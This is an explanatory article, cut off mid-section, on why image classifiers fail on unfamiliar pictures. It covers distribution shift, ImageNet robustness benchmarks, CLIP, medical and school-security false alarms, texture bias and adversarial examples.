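# Why Computer Vision Systems Fail on Unfamiliar Images, and Why the Causes Are Hard to Find

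## What does an image classifier learn, and what is a distribution shift?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as the species of an animal or the presence of a tumour. Classifiers often do well on pictures like the ones used to train them, and much worse on others. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this gap with camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wild animals. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the ten cameras that had supplied its training pictures, and 41% of pictures from nine other cameras in the same region, the American Southwest. The species were the same, but the cameras and the ground in front of them were different.

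A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on. Why it causes errors depends on how the classifier learns.

### Training and held-out testing

The program receives a picture as a grid of numbers. Beery and colleagues used pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 268,203 numbers per picture. A neural network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as setting negative sums to zero. The last layer produces one score for each class on a fixed list, which contained 15 kinds of animal in the camera-trap study.

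A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If a picture scores 2 for coyote, 1 for bobcat and 0 for rabbit, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model's answer is "coyote". A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

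Training uses pictures that people have labelled. For each picture, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability on the correct label falls. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability. For the animal above, the loss is 0.41 if it is a coyote and 1.41 if it is a bobcat. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of pictures. Beery and colleagues started with a network already trained this way on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and continued training it on 13,553 camera-trap pictures.

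A network could reach a low loss by memorising its training pictures, so engineers hold some pictures back. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual split into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for detecting memorisation during training, and a test set that stays unused until the end. Engineers usually split their data at random, so all three sets come from the same source. Beery and colleagues split the pictures from their ten training cameras in a similar way, using even days for training and odd days for testing. They alternated the days because a single cut-off date made the test harder, as vegetation and animals changed with the seasons. The 19% error rate was therefore measured on new pictures from the same cameras, taken at about the same time of year as the training pictures.

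### What the procedure leaves open

The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label, so the network can learn to use any property of the pictures that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would think it relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures where position was no longer linked to shape.

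The network had learned to classify by position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no network could infer from those pictures that people wanted it to classify by shape. Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task.

A network's design somewhat limits which rule it learns. In the toy network, every number in one layer fed every number in the next. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position, so a star produces much the same response wherever it lies. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns. The camera-trap classifier was a convolutional network, as were most image classifiers of the 2010s.

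Vision transformers, which became common after 2020, cut a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others, so opposite corners of a picture can influence each other from the first layer. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about how pictures are laid out than convolutional networks do, so they generally need more training data.

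Vision-language models train on images and text together. Some convert a picture and several candidate captions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs inside the network, and pick the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Others write their answer out in words. Neither kind needs a fixed list of classes, but both still make mistakes on unfamiliar scenes. One Australian user complained in 2026 that home cameras running Google's Gemini kept reporting cats as raccoons, which do not live wild in Australia, and sometimes kangaroos as people. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* suggests that the cause is too little international training data. That is plausible, but one user's complaints cannot establish it.

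### The three forms of distribution shift

Write *x* for a picture and *y* for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, in other words how often a picture like this one turns up with a label like that one. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the expected error rate of a classifier *f* with weights *w* as

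R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) p(x, y) dx dy

where L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training can only lower an estimate of R from examples that follow the training distribution. If p(x, y) changes, R can change too, although every weight stays where it was. Moreno-Torres and colleagues accordingly define a shift as any case in which the joint distribution in training differs from the one in use: P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y). They wrote partly to clear up the vocabulary. They had found half a dozen names for the same idea, and one paper that defined a single form of shift in two incompatible ways.

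The joint distribution P(x, y) of images x and labels y factors as either P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y). Here P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the image, and P(x|y) is the probability of an image given its label. The standard forms of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them, where a cartoon cat still has the label "cat". The camera traps are mostly a case of covariate shift, since Beery and colleagues found a similar mix of species at old and new cameras and judged that the mix probably did not account for the extra errors. In hospitals, the change may come from a different scanner, which Castro and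 colleagues call acquisition shift, or from patients of a different age, which they call population shift.

A classifier can make more errors after a shift even when the right answers have not changed, because more of the data can fall where it was already wrong. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example in which a single number stands for the whole picture. The label is almost always "no" well below zero and "yes" well above it. The training data form two clusters, centred on −2 and 2, and in use the clusters move to −1 and 1. A classifier might have drawn its boundary at 0.8 when the true one is at 0. If the clusters are of equal size, only about 2% of the training data fall between the two boundaries, so training barely penalises the mistake. In use, about 19% of the data fall there.

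Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while P(x|y) stays the same. Medical researchers usually call it prevalence shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), the share of breast masses that were malignant differed by source, with 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD.

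If nothing else has changed, Bayes' rule corrects the prediction by multiplying the odds that a mass is malignant by the new odds of malignancy in the population and dividing by the old. If a model that is well calibrated for Duke's mix gives a mass a 0.70 chance of being malignant, a mass with the same appearance at Emory should get 0.49. A rule that flags anything above 0.5 would therefore flag the mass at Duke but not at Emory.

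The correction works only if malignant and benign masses look the same in both places. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), applying it when the images themselves have changed can drastically degrade a model's probabilities and clinical results. Real datasets rarely differ in only one way. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and iCAD's were older, and the breast-mass researchers judged that all five of Castro and colleagues' shift types were relevant to their data.

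In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, so P(y|x) differs while P(x) stays the same. The Australian camera owner also complained that Gemini kept calling utes "trucks". The same photograph of an open-bed vehicle should be labelled "ute" in Australia and "truck" in the United States. This also happens in medicine when two hospitals use different grading scales, or when trainees label the scans at one hospital and senior radiologists label them at the other. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for this except recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them by hand.

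New classes complicate the scheme. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates label shift with a class that was missing from training. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has no correct answer for such an out-of-distribution image, but the softmax still divides all the probability among the listed classes. The wildlife study *WildIng* (2026) trained models on pictures of Serengeti animals and tested them on Beery and colleagues' pictures. Both the scenery and the list of species changed, so the study had to leave the leading fixed-list methods out of its comparison.

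### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Many deployed systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a tumour or a gun. The model gives the image a score, and the system flags it when the score passes a decision threshold that somebody has chosen. Suppose a model scores chest X-rays from nine patients for pneumonia. The four patients with pneumonia get 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five without it get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

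| Threshold | Pneumonia cases above it | Sensitivity | Healthy patients above it | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, four positives and five negatives make 20 pairs, and if the positive case scores higher in 17 of them, the AUROC is 0.85.

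Under a pure label shift, the AUROC, sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same, but the share of flags that are correct can fall sharply. Suppose the model reads 1,000 X-rays at the 0.50 threshold, and half of the patients have pneumonia. It flags 375 sick patients and 100 healthy ones, so 79% of its flags are correct. If only 40 of the 1,000 have pneumonia, it flags 30 sick patients and 192 healthy ones, so 14% are correct. An AUROC can also depend on very few cases. On the iCAD images, it would depend on just two benign masses.

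A school security system in Maryland shows the effects of such a choice. On October 20, 2025, software from the company Omnilert, which searches camera images for guns, flagged a 16-year-old who had a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him. Omnilert later explained that its software sends every possible gun to human reviewers because the company considers missing a real weapon the worst error, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. That priority favors a low threshold, which also produces more false alarms. The county had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reports that fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

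According to the complaint in the students' November 2026 lawsuit, this alert had a confidence rating of 90%, so a moderately higher threshold might not have prevented it (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*).

### What engineers and operators need to know

An engineer builds, tests or repairs a model. An operator, such as a radiologist, driver or school principal, uses or supervises the deployed system. When the system errs, the operator has minutes or seconds to judge whether that output is right and decide what to do about it.

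At Kenwood, the operators had most of the information they needed. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who received alerts only for awareness, reported it to the school's police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. A clearer sign that colleagues had already dismissed the alert would have helped the principal, but an explanation of why the software had confused a snack with a gun would not.

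Sometimes looking at the image is enough to suggest why a system made a mistake. A Houston woman's home camera reported that a neighbour's house was on fire, but when she played the video, she saw the red brake lights of a car, according to Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* (2026).

To prevent the next error, an engineer needs to know what caused this one, and accounts of the Kenwood false alarm differ. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it had made it look like a gun. The Inspector General concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered the alert, not the bag. The first explanation might call for more training pictures in evening light, and the second for more pictures of hands holding harmless things. Neither explanation establishes a distribution shift, since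 a detector with a low threshold also raises false alarms on familiar scenes. An engineer could test the explanations by running the detector again on copies of the image with the bag recoloured or the hand moved. Omnilert has said that its privacy policy prevents it from sharing the image, so outside engineers cannot run this test.

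## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on unfamiliar images?

Beery and colleagues' camera-trap classifier made more than twice as many errors when the cameras changed. Most other measurements of lost accuracy use ImageNet, because research groups have trained hundreds of classifiers on it. Its standard version has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, plus a test set that researchers have used to compare classifiers for more than a decade. Several groups have built new test sets with ImageNet's classes, so researchers can test existing classifiers on unfamiliar pictures without retraining them.

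### The new ImageNet test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set as faithfully as they could. They took new pictures from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that showed each class, using the original instructions. Classifiers were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the 10,000 new pictures than on the original test set. The accuracy of the best classifier on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

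The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is about one point. Overuse of the old test set is also an unlikely cause. If engineers had tuned their classifiers to its particular pictures, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder because of how the workers had chosen them.

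Researchers built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of pictures, using the share of workers who had picked each picture as an example of its class. On the set whose shares matched those of the original test set, classifiers lost 11.8 points on average. On the set limited to pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, the loss was 3.2 points. On the set of the ten most-picked pictures in each class, classifiers scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set.

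For ObjectNet (2019), Andrei Barbu and colleagues had crowd workers photograph objects with deliberately varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Google's Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of 2020, got 88.3% right on ImageNet and 68.5% on ObjectNet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The two scores cover different classes, so the 20-point gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar images.

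ImageNet-C (2019), by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, consists of copies of the original test pictures damaged in 15 ways, each at five strengths. The types of damage include noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and heavy JPEG compression. Recht and colleagues noted that standard classifiers scored significantly lower on such copies.

ImageNet-A is a set of undamaged photographs that a classifier got wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by running ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on labelled photographs from the web and discarding those it classified correctly. They also discarded its low-confidence mistakes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), which left 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. A different network, DenseNet-121, got only about 2% of them right, so the mistakes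 were not specific to ResNet-50.

ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) lists its size as about 30,000 images. In 2020, the best classifier trained on ImageNet alone scored 57.8% on this dataset.

### Accuracy on the line

The classifiers in Recht and colleagues' study kept nearly the same order on the new test set as on the old one. A straight line fitted their scores well:

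new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in more than 3,000 trained models. Existing theory gave little reason to expect it. The theory limits how far the two accuracies can differ when two sets of images differ by a given amount, but within that limit a classifier could land anywhere.

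Miller and colleagues found that models often fell close to a line. R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line, was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For photographs from new camera traps, it was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for the others. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the number of training pictures from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

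Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give every picture a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill *s*, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

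Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. This holds for each of two test sets, so plotting the transformed accuracies on one set against those on the other gives a straight line. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every classifier's score without changing their order. Recht and colleagues offered this model to show how a line could arise, and warned against taking it as the true explanation. Miller and colleagues used the same transformation in their plots.

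Accuracy on familiar images does not always predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Camelyon17 is a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on new images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95% on images from another hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with noisy data and enough irrelevant features, the models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on unfamiliar data.

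### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new images mostly follows accuracy on old ones, a high score on new images may only mean that a classifier is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two. It is the accuracy on the new test set minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

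ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary classifiers. A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Most of the techniques gave no measurable benefit on new, unaltered photographs. Success on artificially damaged pictures correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, meaning accuracy above what a standard classifier's score on the original test set would predict. Only training on far more data helped on several kinds of new photographs, and it helped little. In the best case it cut the drop on the rebuilt test set from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network, trained on 300 million pictures, scored slightly below the predicted accuracy.

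### What CLIP changed

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, broke this pattern. It was trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. It can classify ImageNet pictures by treating the class names as captions, without training on ImageNet's labels. This is called zero-shot classification.

The largest CLIP model got 76.2% right on ImageNet and 70.1% on the rebuilt test set. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% for a classifier with that ImageNet score. CLIP's effective robustness was therefore 70.1 − 64.4 = 5.7 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, which would give a slightly different figure.)

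The gains were larger on other test sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Noisy Student, which trained on 300 million extra images, and for CLIP used in two ways.

| Test set | Noisy Student | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, with a classifier fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
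| ImageNet-R | 74.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6 | 60.2 | 57.4 |

ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. For the last column, CLIP's developers kept its embeddings and trained a simple classifier on them with ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but lowered it on four of the five other sets. Fitting a model closely to one source of pictures can therefore undo some of the robustness it gained from broader training.

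CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so its results did not show which difference explained its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five candidates: the number of training pictures, their variety, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the loss function. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and these captions using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so captions alone did not add robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause. Captions helped indirectly,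 because they let engineers use varied pictures from the web without paying anyone to label them.

### Variety or overlap?

CLIP might have done well because the test sets were no longer unfamiliar. A large enough collection of web pictures will include sketches, cartoons and perhaps the test pictures themselves. CLIP's developers searched its training data for copies of pictures from 35 test sets and found a median of 2.2% of each set there. They estimated that these copies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any set. Their search could miss copies, and it did not count pictures that were merely similar.

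*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether CLIP does well on unfamiliar images because it was trained on similar ones. The study used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. A model trained on LAION got 35% of test sketches right when the collection held nothing close to them, and up to 69% when it held near-copies. The researchers then removed every training picture that was closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, about 8.3 million of 200 million pictures. A model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would have scored about 14%, so most of CLIP's advantage remained.

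That experiment left many sketches in the training data. It removed a sketch of a dog that resembled a test sketch of a dog, for example, but could keep sketches of other animals. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed all renditions and trained CLIP models on natural photographs only. On test sets of natural photographs, these models did as well as models trained on equally large random samples of LAION. On most test sets of renditions, they were only about 40% as accurate as those models.

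The two results are compatible. CLIP needed to have seen many drawings to classify the test sketches well, but not near-copies of them. Its robustness came from the variety of its training data, which helped mainly on the kinds of pictures the data covered. CLIP's developers found almost no training images like those in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of the MNIST digits correctly, while one of the simplest classifiers, working directly on the pixels, got 92.5%.

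### Results from 2025 and 2026

The older test sets have become less useful as training collections have grown. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that LAION already contains plenty of noisy, blurred and compressed pictures, so the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer unfamiliar. They designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They compared 58 models with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and chose among 16 broad classes. Accuracy varied far more between models on these pictures than on ImageNet-C, and the best models matched or beat the best people.

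Milder changes to images also reduce accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of ordinary editing, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness, to the inputs of six large models from OpenAI and Meta. The models' embeddings were generally not robust to the edits, and classifiers that used those embeddings became less accurate. In the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) tested models on computer-generated objects with controlled changes of viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. ResNet-50's accuracy fell drastically. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two newer models trained on unlabeled pictures, were much more robust but still failed on views from above. As with CLIP, further training on ImageNet often made such models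 worse in one respect, because they came to rely more on the background.

General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures are harder to test in this way. Their developers rarely publish the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which pictures are unfamiliar. Recent tests instead use questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, some with pictures and some in text only. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. A starting question was kept only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote close variants of each starting question to make groups of four.

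The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues counted a group of question variants only if a model was consistently right on all of them across repeated tries. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the stricter measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

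*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) counted perception errors by type on 387 visual tasks, comparing four models working alone with the same models running inside agent software, which lets them work in several steps. The software reduced the cases in which a model misidentified an object or person from 181 to 147, but it reduced the cases in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space only from 102 to 101.

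### Does "brittle" overstate the problem?

Some of Recht and colleagues' own results count against their description of the classifiers they tested as brittle, a word many researchers have used since. The drop in accuracy on the rebuilt test set almost disappeared when they chose pictures that most workers had picked, so part of the drop reflects how hard the pictures were. Classifiers that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, so ordinary progress on the old test set carried over to the new one.

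Test sets made of known failures can also mislead. The 2% score on ImageNet-A is partly a result of choosing images that a classifier had already gotten wrong. Taori and colleagues found that for classifiers better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. *Humanity's First Exam* selected questions in a similar way, and the best models still answered nearly all of them. People also make mistakes on strange pictures, and the best models made no more mistakes than the best people on Li and colleagues' distorted images.

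The main reply is that many of these pictures are hard only for machines. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified the original and rebuilt ImageNet pictures about equally well. A high average accuracy is also not enough for an operator, who has to act on one answer at a time. In Kelly and colleagues' study, even the five best models failed to be consistently right on about one in seven groups of easy questions.

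The objection is fairly strong by now for everyday photographs, since web training data covers most of what people photograph. It is much weaker for images that are rare on the web, such as a particular hospital's tissue slides. A hospital choosing among the Camelyon17 models with 95% accuracy could not have known from that figure whether a model would reach 95% or 50% on the hospital's own slides. It would have had to test the models on those slides, which is called external validation.

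## Why do their mistakes look so unlike human ones?

External validation can show a hospital how often a model fails on its slides, but someone still has to judge which outputs to doubt. Most of the networks that researchers have tested don't tend to fail on the same images as people, so imagining what would confuse a person, such as fog, darkness or a half-hidden object, is not a reliable way to judge.

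### Familiar objects in odd poses

People can usually recognise a fire truck lying on its side. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether classifiers can. It used 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. A rendering program drew each object against a plain background, in a pose set by three angles of rotation and three position coordinates.

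The researchers first made computer-generated pictures of each object from 36 common viewpoints. Google's Inception-v3 network labelled 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own test photographs, so the computer-generated look was not a serious obstacle. When the researchers then chose poses at random, the network labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object.

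A person would also fail to recognise the object in some of those poses, because they put it far from the camera, and the network's correct answers were mostly at close range. But when the researchers started from a correctly labelled pose and changed one angle at a time, a turn of only 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to cause a mistake. The mistakes also didn't follow a pattern that an operator could memorise. The network gave the 30 objects 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7.

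One likely cause is that photographers mostly show objects upright and from the usual side, so other views are rare in the training data. Adding those views helped only partly. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet, a network from 2012, on pictures of the 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. Leinberger's tests showed that newer networks handle odd views better, though not perfectly.

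Odd poses confuse people too, but mostly when they have little time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people correctly named 69.8% of objects in such poses after seeing them for 40 milliseconds, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time. Even at 40 milliseconds, they failed on different pictures from the networks, because they relied more on an object's structure and the networks more on its details. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that people take longer the further an object is turned from upright, while a standard network does the same amount of computation for every picture. Operators with time to look will therefore find many of these pictures easy and have no reason to expect the system to get them wrong.

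### Surface against shape

An experiment on texture also shows this reliance on details. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of a second. Four standard networks had all classified the source pictures correctly, so trouble recognizing one of the source pictures could not explain a network's choice on the combined picture.

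People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The researchers counted the answers that matched either the shape or the surface, and calculated the share that matched the shape:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
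| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained on repainted pictures | 81% |

To most people the cat with elephant skin is a cat. ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a confidence of 64%.

The networks may rely on texture because it is enough for the task. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct ImageNet label was among its top five predictions 70% of the time. They then repainted the whole ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network scored only 10% on this new task. ResNet-50, trained on the repainted pictures, relied on shape instead, as the last row of the table shows. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training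 pictures.

Shape bias has two weaknesses as a measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that when style transfer copies an object's texture, it can also copy parts of its outline, so some "texture" answers may be responses to that object's shape. The formula also ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that gave the shape label for five pictures, the texture label for one and a wrong answer for the other 1,274 would have a shape bias of 83%.

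*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still relied mostly on texture when tested on a new set of images whose texture and shape conflict, while networks trained with guidance from text relied markedly more on shape.

### Changes too small to see

Some errors come from changes that people can't see. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered very slightly, in a calculated way, so that a network mislabels it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how such small changes can have a large effect.

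Take the simplest kind of classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input numbers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose every input moves by a small amount *e*, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. Each of these moves raises the score, so the total rise is

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If *m* is 0.01 and *e* is 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the score rises by about 15. Each input has moved by less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Under the softmax, a rise of 15 in one class's score multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about three million.

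Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift from random noise is *e* × 0.01 × √n, or about 0.04. The flaws in a grainy or badly compressed photograph are close to random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on random noise gave almost no protection, with networks still mislabelling 86% to 90% of adversarial images of handwritten digits.

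The argument is exact for a weighted sum, which deep networks only approximate. Even a weighted sum need not be vulnerable, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) showed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They built two classes of artificial images for which the usual procedure turned a member of one class into a genuine member of the other. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks respond in an unusually non-linear way along the directions that fool them, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. The arithmetic shows how many tiny changes can add up, but it does not explain which networks and images are vulnerable.

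Adversarial images are mainly a concern where someone wants the system to fail, because weather and cameras do not alter every pixel in a direction chosen to cause an error. They also matter for accidental errors because they show what kind of information networks use.

### Patterns that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the tiny changes work because they alter real information. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

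E[y · f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still correlates positively with the correct label after the most damaging small change to each picture. Furriness might be robust. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might be useful without being robust, but training rewards both kinds of feature equally.

To test whether such fragile features exist, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, changed it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network only on the altered images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

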